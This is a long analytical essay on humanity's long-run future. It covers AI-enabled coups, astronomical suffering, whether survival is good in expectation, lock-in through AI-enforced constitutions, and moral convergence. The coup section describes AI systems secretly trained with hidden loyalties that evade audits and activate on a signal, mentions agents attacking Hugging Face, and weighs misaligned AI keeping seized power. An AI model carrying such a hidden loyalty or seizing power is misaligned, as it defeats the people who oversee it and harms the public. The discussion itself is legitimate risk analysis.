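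These checks can fail for decades, as they have in North Korea, where one family has held power for three generations. AI could remove them altogether. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler could act even if everyone refused to help, and the machines could go on enforcing his wishes after he dies. Researchers fear what they call stable totalitarianism, in which a regime controls nearly every part of life and has no realistic prospect of ending.

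### How a small group could take power

Someone who plots a coup today has to recruit officers, any of whom might refuse or inform on the rest. Soldiers outside the plot also have to believe it will succeed, or they will stay loyal to the government. Davidson describes these obstacles in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power without human recruits. They think this could happen even in established democracies, and they describe three routes.

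A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. He wouldn't need to do this in secret, because each step could have an ordinary justification, such as cheaper administration or the need to match a rival's drones. The danger is that these systems would obey him even when his orders conflict with the law. An army of machines that always obey their commander would remove a check that exists in a human army, where thousands of people might refuse to fire on a crowd.

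Someone inside an AI company could train its systems to have a hidden loyalty to that person while appearing to serve their users. The systems would pass their security tests, be deployed in the armed forces, and act on that loyalty only when that person gave the signal. Once AI does most AI research, a hidden loyalty could spread, because each generation of systems would help design the next and fewer people would be checking the work.

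The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. If AI research speeds up sharply, the leading project could get far ahead, and a few executives or officials might control abilities that nobody else has. They could use superhuman planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power gradually, until nobody could stop them from taking the rest of it.

Exclusive access is decisive only if the lead is large, since rivals with nearly equal systems could detect the plot and help the government resist. Loyal workforces and hidden loyalties don't need such a lead, because they turn the state's own machines against it, but they do depend on how far the state has automated its forces. Officers, judges and legislators have good reasons to keep a veto, and armies buy equipment slowly, so there should be some time to notice the danger. However, a government that expected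 to lose a war might automate its forces without taking that time.

Hidden loyalties would also have to survive further training and escape detection by auditors, and it isn't clear how hard that would be. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, even though nobody had trained those agents to conceal a loyalty.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AI-enabled coups* doubts that human takeover and AI takeover are separate dangers. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and he can't use people to control it because most people oppose him. Misaligned systems could then easily keep the power for themselves. If they hand it to him instead, that suggests they were aligned and that AI takeover was unlikely in that future anyway.

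This affects how much good preventing coups would do. Suppose that AI takes power in 20% of futures, a small group does in 10%, and neither does in 70%. If every coup were prevented and that 10% were divided proportionally between the other two outcomes, the chance of AI takeover would rise by about two percentage points. If the commenter is right, the rise would be smaller, and some of the original 20% would also disappear, because those takeovers began as coup attempts. The argument seems sound, and it gives an ambitious leader who believes it a selfish reason not to attempt a coup.

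A coup in one country falls far short of permanent world tyranny. The new ruler would face foreign governments with AI of their own, and he would have to defeat them, absorb them or hold them off indefinitely. The three routes are a much better explanation of how he might take power at home than of how he would keep it forever.

*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that even a permanent world dictatorship could be anything from maximally good to maximally bad, depending on what the dictator wants. A vain but mild ruler might keep billions of people comfortable and forbid them only politics. On a linear view, the main fault of his regime might be that it leaves other galaxies empty. People who value self-government for its own sake would object to the regime even if everyone were comfortable. A cruel ruler who could also create minds would be the most frightening.

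### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sets the threshold at several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. Factory farming therefore doesn't qualify, although farmers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*.

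Baumann's threshold is high by today's standards but low by cosmic ones. If a happy civilisation spread across 10²² stars, and one star system in a billion contained as much suffering as Earth does now, the total would be 10¹³ times the suffering on Earth today. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, says that mixed futures like this generally count as s-risks, however many fortunate lives they also contain. The Center's guide concentrates on worse futures, in which suffering is large even in proportion to the whole.

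Baumann sorts s-risks by what causes them. An *incidental* s-risk arises when people or machines cause suffering while pursuing another goal. Factory farms, for example, make animals miserable as a side effect of producing cheap food. In future, an AI might simulate vast numbers of people to learn how humans behave, and the simulated people might be able to suffer. Bostrom called this "mindcrime", according to the Center for Reducing Suffering. People might also make such simulations for entertainment, as they once watched gladiators fight. Animals evolved to learn partly through pain, so engineers might find that artificial minds learn faster with something similar.

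An *agential* s-risk comes from someone who wants to cause harm, perhaps out of sadism, hatred of another group, or a belief that wrongdoers deserve endless punishment. A *natural* s-risk arises without the involvement of a powerful agent. For example, if wild animals lived on many planets, hunger, disease and predators could cause astronomical suffering. If humans had spread the animals there, Baumann would call the suffering incidental. He worries least about natural s-risks, since we have seen no sign of life elsewhere and have little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

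The worst cases depend on being able to create new victims. Knutsson observes that a fixed population can suffer only so much, even if the lives are terrible and very long. Digital minds would remove that limit, because anyone with enough computers could copy them. These minds might also have no legal protection and no way to leave. But a negative number in a training algorithm isn't pain by itself, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all. If they can't, many of the largest s-risks disappear.

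Conflict is dangerous partly because it strengthens hatred and the desire for revenge, and partly because each side may threaten the other. A threat targets what the other side cares about, so someone threatening a compassionate opponent would threaten to cause suffering. If the opponent refuses to give in, the side that made the threat may carry it out to make its future threats believable, even if both sides dislike suffering.

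For similar reasons, the Center's guide says that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. An aligned AI could carry out a sadist's intentions, while a misaligned AI whose only goal was to cover the planet with machinery would kill everyone but might leave no one to suffer. An AI that tried to fill the universe with minds and got one important detail wrong could be far worse.

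No one has a good estimate of how likely these outcomes are. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and warns that s-risks nobody has thought of might outweigh all of them together. According to *Review of the book* (Rozas, 2023), his later book, *Avoiding the Worst*, treats s-risks as "not negligible", which could mean anything from one in ten to one in a million. The Center's guide considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. The field is also very small. 80,000 Hours lists two key organisations, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The first publishes Baumann's typology and he is a trustee of the second, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

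### Whether survival is good in expectation

Avoiding extinction keeps open the futures that are worse than extinction, along with the good ones. Whether survival is good in expectation depends on how bad those futures can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* explores this with a thought experiment about a future called "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. In the thought experiment, this future is certain unless someone uses a new technology. With probability p, the technology brings civilisation to a painless end before the suffering begins. With probability 1 − p, it leads to the same kind of future with ten times as many beings suffering.

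Give the original hell a value of −1 and extinction a value of 0. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when

10 × (1 − p) < 1, so that p > 0.9.

(The paper prints this condition the wrong way round.) If badness had a floor and the original hell was close to it, the larger one might be only 10% worse. A 10% chance of escape would then justify the gamble. MacAskill and Assadi prefer the tenfold figure. They conclude that badness has no floor, because making any hell much bigger could apparently make it twice as bad.

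Combined with a low limit on goodness, this can make extinction look attractive. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star has a value of 1, and that this is already close to the best possible. A civilisation that devoted all 10²² stars within reach to suffering would have a value of −10²² or lower. If the chance of that future is q, the expected loss from it is at least q × 10²², while the expected gain from all other futures is at most about 1. Survival is therefore bad in expectation if q is more than one in 10²², roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row, and nobody could justify being that sure the worst will not happen.

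MacAskill and Assadi use the result against people who defend Maxipok by claiming that a low limit on goodness makes any surviving future about as good as any other. On that view, the sensible policy might be to promote extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends. MacAskill and Assadi don't conclude that humanity should die out. Most people would take this implication as a reason to reject the view, which seems right, but anyone who gives the view some credence still has to decide how much weight it gets.

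The choice of weights can reverse which of two plans looks better. In Forethought's edition of *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill extend their example of a person with equal confidence in three moral views to include futures worse than extinction. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the view that sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, and also on the view that limits both, but −10,000 on the view that limits only how good it can be. A cautious plan offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold plan offers a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

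Averaging these numbers directly gives the cautious plan about 0.5 and the bold plan about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Now suppose the worst future is equally bad on the view with no limits and the view that limits only the good. This is arguably right, since both views treat suffering in the same way. The numbers from the view with no limits must then be multiplied by 10,000. The cautious plan now scores about 170 and the bold plan about 1,700, so the ranking reverses even though the person's beliefs about the future haven't changed.

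### Replies in favour of survival

A linear view doesn't cap goodness at a low level, so a vast good can balance a vast evil. The overall value of the future then depends on how common each is. MacAskill and Assadi expect some future actors to try to maximise the good and far fewer to try to maximise the bad. If that is true, and if future minds could feel joy as intense as the worst misery, survival looks good on a linear view. The evidence for both claims is mostly armchair reasoning.

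Someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness can still reach the same answer. In draft work, MacAskill roughly estimates that, after allowing for moral uncertainty, bads deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. If a civilisation puts all its resources into either goods or equally intense bads, then with a weight of 4, its future is worth having as long as less than 20% of the resources go to bads. With a weight of 10, the limit is about 9%. A future in which cruelty is rare would easily stay under either limit, but one built on something like factory farming might not.

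Based on his estimate, MacAskill suspects that trying to make good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, though he is far from certain. He expects bad things to be less common than missed opportunities for good. He adds that reducing s-risks is so difficult that many people who work on it have concluded they are "clueless".

The source for that last remark makes a narrower claim. In January 2025, Clifton (2025) explained in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* why he was stepping down as the Center's executive director. He had become increasingly convinced that nobody can tell whether efforts to reduce s-risks lower or raise expected suffering. The other researchers on the Center's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors took the arguments seriously and admitted that the low probability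 of the worst outcomes makes it hard to find reliable ways to prevent them. They still thought the work should continue, and in August 2026 the Center was still doing it, with Clifton among its trustees.

Clifton's doubts don't clearly favour MacAskill's side. He thinks it plausible that people are also clueless about how to increase total welfare, which would count against work on better futures too. He moved to funding animal welfare, but he isn't confident that even this work is exempt from his doubts.

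Another argument for survival is that humanity could think further about ethics and act on the results, whereas extinction would end the inquiry. The Center's guide answers that futures full of suffering tend to be ones in which humane values have already lost control. A misaligned AI or a tyrant won't change course because philosophers have made progress, and civilisations separated by light years may be unable to coordinate. This reply weakens the argument in the cases that matter most, because survival preserves useful options only if reasonably well-meaning people will be able to use them.

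Extinction might not leave the universe empty, either. If aliens would otherwise settle our part of it, the value of our survival depends partly on whether they would do better or worse than us. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that even a view that places no limit on how bad a future can be could favour human survival, if an alien civilisation would be more likely to create a terrible future. Because we know nothing about such aliens, this possibility adds uncertainty but gives us little reason for hope.

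### Risking suffering for someone else's benefit

Knutsson objects to the whole practice of adding up goods and bads, arguing that it matters who bears a risk and why. Suppose you drive fast to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent lifelong pain. Most people would think you were right, even though you put pedestrians at slightly greater risk. Driving just as fast to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify. He calls the extra pleasure a *pure benefit*, because it doesn't reduce anything bad.

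On this account, the happiness of people who don't yet exist may also be a pure benefit, because nobody suffers from not having been born. If ensuring that trillions of happy people exist also creates a risk that others will suffer extremely, those others bear the risk without their consent, for the sake of someone else's pure benefit. Knutsson concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that don't raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. He suggests that moral improvement and preventing wars, for example, should help either way.

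An obvious objection is that the principle seems to count against having children, since any child might have a terrible life and a child who is never born doesn't miss a good one. Knutsson could reply that most parents take a small risk and can do a lot to protect their child, unlike someone who helps to launch a civilisation across the galaxy. That difference is real, but it makes the conclusion depend on the size of the risk again. Preventing extinction is also not a pure benefit for the people who would otherwise die in it. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, though he says his argument doesn't simply apply that doubt.

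Neither his argument nor the one from unlimited badness justifies causing extinction. If it is wrong to expose people to great harm without their consent, it is even more clearly wrong to kill them. MacAskill warns against doing something harmful because an abstract argument supports it.

### How moral views rank the outcomes

*Negative utilitarianism* gives absolute priority to preventing suffering, or at least intense suffering. A less extreme view, *the Asymmetry*, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can still care deeply about making existing people happier. Classical utilitarianism gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering. Some people care only about those now alive, and some put self-government above welfare.

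The table compares the outcomes as if each had already happened, so it leaves out their probabilities. Classical utilitarians may consider vast suffering the worst outcome and still work mainly on preventing extinction, if they think extinction is much more likely and expect most futures in which humanity survives to be good.

| Moral view | Human extinction | AI takeover | Permanent tyranny | Vast suffering |
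|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Loses nearly all value | Loses nearly all value, unless the machines live well | Depends on the ruler's aims | Worst, if suffering outweighs happiness |
| Low limit on goodness, none on badness | Loses little, and may be better than the gamble of surviving | Depends on how much suffering follows | Depends on how much suffering follows | Worst, by a factor of up to 10²² or more |
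| The Asymmetry | Bad for those who die, but lives that never begin are no loss | Bad for its human victims and for any miserable machines | Bad, especially if new lives aren't worth living | Worst |
| Negative utilitarianism | Bad only for the suffering it involves, and prevents later suffering | Depends on how much suffering follows | Depends on how much suffering follows | Worst |
| Concern only for people now alive | Worst, if it happens soon | Joint worst, if it kills everyone soon | Bad, but many people survive | Counts only if people now alive are among the victims |
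| Self-government above welfare | Ends self-government, but nobody lives without it | Joint worst, if people live on under machines | Joint worst | Bad mainly if the victims are also powerless |

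## How an outcome could become permanent

People alive today can steer the long-run future only if some effects of their choices last. Extinction is permanent, but it is much less obvious that a tyranny, a constitution or a moral belief could last for millions of years, since no government in history has come close.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

Lock-in happens when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. One example would be a world government with laws that machines enforce and nobody has the power to repeal. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that this definition fits some important cases badly. A ruling group might be able to change its laws but never want to. A society might also swing between boom and collapse forever, never staying in one state.

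MacAskill prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under it, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. *What is lock-in*, which collects rival definitions, includes a stricter one that Riedel used earlier. It requires a single AGI authority at the top of the world order, with values that never change.

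Persistent path-dependence is the weaker notion. It describes an effect that could easily not have happened, that we should expect to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after someone builds aligned superintelligence. Either country's system of government might change many times later, but the starting point could still matter.

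Path dependence and lock-in differ only in degree. Suppose two countries are in a contest, and digital minds have a 50% chance of eventually gaining legal rights. If one country's victory would raise that chance to 60% and the other's would lower it to 40%, the contest has a path-dependent effect. If the figures were 99% and 1%, most people would call it lock-in.

### A constitution that machines enforce

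*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could preserve a set of goals indefinitely. In MacAskill's retelling, one country, company or alliance dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last. It first trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. Later judges can read a written constitution differently, but an AGI could preserve an interpretation along with the text, in enough detail to settle cases the text doesn't mention.

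The training might fail, in which case the AGI would enforce whatever it had learned instead. Even a well-trained AGI would face questions on which the drafters had no view, such as whether a mind that copies itself a million times gets a million votes. Several answers might fit the text equally well. The arrangement could be just as durable despite this ambiguity, but the drafters wouldn't know which answers they were making permanent.

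Next, the AGI needs the power to enforce the constitution. It could run the state directly, or every military and police machine could obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. These machines would watch for anyone trying to build others that would not obey the constitution. They would replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey brought down past regimes. But if all the machines run similar software, one flaw could disable or corrupt them all at once.

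The ruling power then stores copies of the AGI in many places to guard against accidents and natural disasters. Suppose there are five sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the surviving sites rebuild the lost ones at the start of each year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. Over a billion years, the risk is about 10%, and with ten sites it falls to about one in 100 billion. Comparing the copies would also catch random copying errors. But the calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, and a war or a computer virus could reach all of them together.

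The AGIs that do the daily work have to keep learning, which could make their goals drift. To guard against this, the ruling power can reload the original AGI from time to time and have it check its successors. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

This seems the least secure part of the plan. The original would have to judge systems that know far more than it does, in a world it has never seen. A more capable successor might mislead it. Teaching it enough to keep up would start to change it too.

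The rulers could also change their minds and amend the constitution. They could prevent this by giving up the power to amend it, but then they couldn't correct a mistake. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) thinks that a very rigid system could increase existential risk by responding badly to unforeseen dangers. He also doubts that we could bind creative and intelligent successors to our values forever. A constitution could instead specify how values may develop, and MacAskill counts a lasting recipe for change as a form of persistence. Such a constitution would be less brittle, but its eventual results would be harder to predict.

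Foreign rivals are a problem for any ruler who doesn't control the whole world. A single country could still lock in its own institutions if it kept a stable share of global power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AGIs enforce it, provided each could verify that all the other's military and police machines were loyal to the treaty. To verify this, people would need to read an AGI's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill expects to be possible in principle. Both countries would have a strong incentive to sign, because they could avoid war.

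None of this has been tested in practice. The writer Holden Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century relies partly on lock-in, and he lists lock-in among its weak points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The argument for AI-enforced institutions shows that several familiar causes of change, such as death, forgetting and disobedience, are not inevitable, but not that the remaining causes are weak enough for anything to last a billion years.

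### More control and fewer surprises

MacAskill argues that values and governments could eventually settle into one lasting state, even though they have changed constantly so far. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. A wheel stops because of friction, so the comparison is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that something will slow changes in values and governments.

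One reason an outcome could become permanent is that people may gain much greater control over the future. Rulers have always died, and they couldn't choose what the next generation would believe. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind, or train a close imitation of it, and who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, that regime might have lasted indefinitely. A later dictator could design citizens who sincerely approve of him, so he wouldn't need to watch them.

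Designing new minds could also make values permanent in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when an older generation dies and a new one grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people can give all new minds the prevailing morality. Adults might alter themselves as well. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some of these changes would last because a person who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting it, has no motive to change back.

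The other reason is that disruptions may become rarer. New technology has often upset the existing order, but a civilisation that had invented nearly everything possible would face few such shocks. It could predict floods and epidemics, and its rulers would make fewer careless mistakes. A world government would have no foreign competitors. This part of the argument is less convincing while several powers remain, since better planning would help rivals and rebels too.

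MacAskill allows that the future could still change after power is concentrated, because a world dictator might step down, or think carefully and change course. He considers careful thought less likely under a dictatorship, because a dictator never has to defend his views in open debate.

### Who gets the stars

A world with many competing powers could also become fixed if none of them could conquer another. International relations scholars speak of defence-dominance when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches each gave defenders this advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. But if defence still had the advantage once there was nothing left to invent, that advantage could be permanent.

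Star systems might be easier to defend than to attack because they are so far apart. An attacker would have to carry everything it needed across light years, while the defender could draw on the energy of a whole star. If so, whoever first settled a system could keep it indefinitely. Owners might sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

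A first-come rule could therefore leave most of space in a few hands for good. An auction would have a similar fault, because whoever was richest at the time could buy the most.

Space settlement might begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total output over a few minutes or hours would be enough energy to send small craft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions.

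This is very speculative. Nobody has fought over a star system, and an attacker who only wanted to destroy one might find it easy, since planets can't be moved out of the way of fast projectiles. Distance is also no defence against ideas or hostile software, which could arrive by radio. Even if owners kept their stars for a billion years, what they did with them could change. Defence-dominance could make the division of resources permanent, but it wouldn't be enough to fix people's values.

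### From ten years to forever

A ruler could make their power permanent in stages, without a billion-year plan from the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make a further 20 likely, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

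If each period of power lasts twice as long as the one before, starting from ten years, 27 periods cover more than a billion years. If each period carries a 10% risk of losing power, the leaders' chance of lasting through all 27 is 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the chance is about 81%. Escape velocity therefore requires each period of power to make the next one safer as well as longer.

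MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to set such a process in motion. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for over two centuries. If the United States developed superintelligence first and based AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long run. They couldn't have foreseen superintelligence, so this is more an example of how an early advantage could become permanent than of skilful steering.

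He also expects people to try to entrench their power or values. Keeping power helps people protect whatever they value, and declining to entrench good values might seem reckless if fascists could take over. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would give governments good reasons to adopt supposedly temporary measures such as mass surveillance. Rulers who expected to live indefinitely would also have a selfish motive.

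MacAskill's historical examples show that people in power have often tried to entrench their values, but not that they usually succeeded. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Pol Pot lost power less than four years after taking it. The crusade that Innocent III launched against the Cathars did succeed, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It may have succeeded because destroying a belief is easier than preserving one.

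MacAskill expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, given without a calculation.

### The case that effects wash out

Many philosophers and economists doubt that anything short of extinction has predictable effects over such periods. On this view, the effects of what we do gradually wash out as later events cancel, reverse or bury them. Tarsney has modelled how predictable influence declines with time. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models an altruist who receives noisy signals about the value of two projects, one aimed at the near future and one at the distant future. The noise grows as the altruist looks further ahead. If it grows fast enough, the near-term project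 can be the better choice even when much more is at stake later.

Schwitzgebel shows how fast small risks add up. If an action's good effects have a 50% chance of washing out each century, the chance that they survive for a billion years is one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He then assumes, much more generously, a 1% chance that humanity locks in good values and nearly eliminates existential risk, followed by only a 1% chance of failure per million years. Even if that lock-in happened, the good effects would have a 0.004% chance of lasting another billion years. He adds that billions of people will live closer to that future than we do, and they will have their own plans and more direct means of carrying them out.

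In the generous version, a lock-in has a 1% chance of failing every million years. It would still last 100 million years on average, so even a 1% chance of achieving it is worth a million years in expectation. One donor's chance of making the difference would be far smaller than 1%. Schwitzgebel's argument is about effects beyond a billion years, and he accepts that some actions might do predictable good for a thousand years.

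His calculations also assume that the risk per year or per million years stays constant, while escape velocity requires it to keep falling. Neither side can observe which assumption is right, so the best available check is historical evidence on how long effects last, though it covers only centuries.

Studies of bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam found that the bombing had no detectable effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's argument. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad uses this evidence to argue that most actions have no large, lasting effect. If a city can recover from bombing, a donation or a law may have even less lasting effect.

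Economists who study persistence have found longer effects, linking the slave trade to mistrust in Africa today, ancient use of the plough to gender roles, and medieval persecution of Jews to Nazi-era violence. *Persistence* (2023) reviews seven such papers, tries to replicate their results, and concludes that together they give "moderate evidence" of causal effects over several generations. In a model from *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, fitted to American data from 1800 to 2000, small, temporary shocks to where people live and work also have effects that last for centuries.

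Some of these findings may be statistical accidents. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so two unrelated maps can match by chance across a whole region. VoxEU's *The standard errors of persistence* recommends caution about studies that don't report a Moran statistic, which measures how strongly neighbours resemble each other. In another survey, *Persistence*, Voth (2020) accepts that misattributed causes and selective testing are common in this research, but concludes that persistence is real.

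The studies make it hard to believe that every effect fades within a few generations. But steering requires predicting which effects will last, and historians can find lasting effects centuries later that nobody could have predicted. The studies also provide no evidence about effects over a million years. If AI removes the old causes of change, history may be a poor guide to whether effects will last or fade.

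### Beliefs that feed on themselves

Some researchers have begun to check current uses of AI for lock-in. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use the term to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade. They worry about a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users in an authoritative tone, and then learn from those users again.

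In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means full trust. The group becomes certain of a false answer when

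(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.2, the product of the three numbers is 0.4 and the group finds the truth. If λ₁ rises to 0.1, the product is 2, and each round of consultation amplifies early errors faster than new measurements can correct them. A large group doesn't automatically pass the threshold, because trust in each member tends to fall as the group grows.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents, each played by a small language model, discussed four contested topics and consulted an AI authority that had learned from them. The agents' opinions were widely spread at first, but after 200 rounds they had gathered near one extreme. However, the agents received no new evidence from outside, and language models may be much more deferential than people.

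Their real-world data came from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity suggested a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

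Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an imperfect sign of what they believe. The study gives some reason to think that AI could narrow the range of opinion, but a one-year decline is very far from permanent, and developers could change how they train models.

### If only extinction lasted

Someone who thinks the effects of all other actions fade over time may conclude that preventing extinction is the only reliable way to improve the very long run. Thorstad's best case for longtermism is an effort of this kind, the American Space Guard Survey. Since the 1990s, it has found about 95% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years.

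Thorstad supposes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that the future would otherwise contain at least 10¹³ people. He estimates that the survey would cost about $7 for each future life saved, but this leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact during the century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, assuming a warning would always be enough to prevent extinction. The best present-day charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. On his highest estimate of 10⁵⁵ future people, though, the survey costs far less than a cent per life, so the result depends almost entirely on how large a future one expects.

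MacAskill argues that human extinction is a less special case than it seems, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, our part of the universe would stay empty in a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first appears, assuming all civilisations were equally good in expectation.

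AI takeover raises the same difficulty more sharply, because calling it a long-run loss means judging that the machines' civilisation would be worse than ours. Someone who makes that judgement can hardly claim it is impossible to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. The second comparison may be harder, but it is of the same kind.

Schwitzgebel goes further and doubts that we can tell whether even extinction would be bad for the world a billion years from now. Suppose humans will almost certainly destroy themselves within 10,000 years and badly damage the planet in the process. If they died out peacefully today instead, then on his made-up numbers the remaining animals would enjoy about twice as much value over the next billion years as the whole world would contain if humans stayed. In another example, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone,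 but if people survive, they are frightened enough to lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century. The war would then raise humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%.

He recommends neither course. He argues that such stories are easy to invent and that we have no good way to check them, including the usual story in which preventing extinction leads to billions of good years. He concedes that an action that would obliterate the whole planet might be an exception. He still supports work on AI risk and climate change because both could harm people over the next several hundred years.

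## Whether societies would correct their course unaided

If civilisations that survive usually become very good in the end, people today need to do little more than keep humanity alive. This could be true even if few possible futures are near-best, because people might aim for one of them and reach it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill examine whether agreement about what is good, growing wealth, and trade between people who still disagree would lead to a mostly-great future. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The 2025 work led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

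### Would people come to agree on what is good?

Moral agreement would be enough only if most people with power reached the same view, the view were right, and they acted on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also require that these people want to do whatever is best, and would change course if they found out they were wrong. By contrast, a woman who gives to the poor because she cares about poor people might carry on even if she learned that something else did more good. A surprising number of people who read Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts expected such agreement. Some thought that even a world dictator would probably work out what is valuable and then bring it about.

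Past moral progress is some evidence that societies would correct their course unaided. Over the past few centuries, most societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and given women more freedom, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. If these changes happened because people became wiser and better educated, more progress may follow.

But we got our values from this same history, so it was bound to look like progress to us. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates this with an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which each person on a beach at sunset sees the line of reflected light pointing straight at them. Liberal values may also have spread for reasons that have little to do with wisdom. Perhaps liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. Or perhaps industrial economies reward liberal societies, in which case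 the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. Pressure to conform can also change sincere beliefs. In 1890, after a long federal campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

A more serious difficulty is that past reforms depended heavily on pressure from the people they helped. Slaves, workers and women protested, organised and argued. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who are never born. Engineers could also design digital minds that never object to servitude, or even enjoy it. Even if past progress was real and its causes persist, they may not help in the cases that will matter most.

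Today's agreement on goods such as health and wealth is also weak evidence of future agreement, because it could end once people can design whole minds and rival theories of wellbeing recommend very different lives. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as a random walk across a plane. The expected distance between two walkers who start together grows with the square root of time, so after a hundred times as many steps they are, on average, about ten times as far apart. This is only an illustration, because a random walk has no destination and people dispute whether moral reflection has one.

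Superintelligent advisers could help people think through moral questions. Bostrom once compared great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because even they can barely do philosophy. AI could correct the factual and logical errors behind many moral disputes and show each person what they would conclude after millions of years of reflection.

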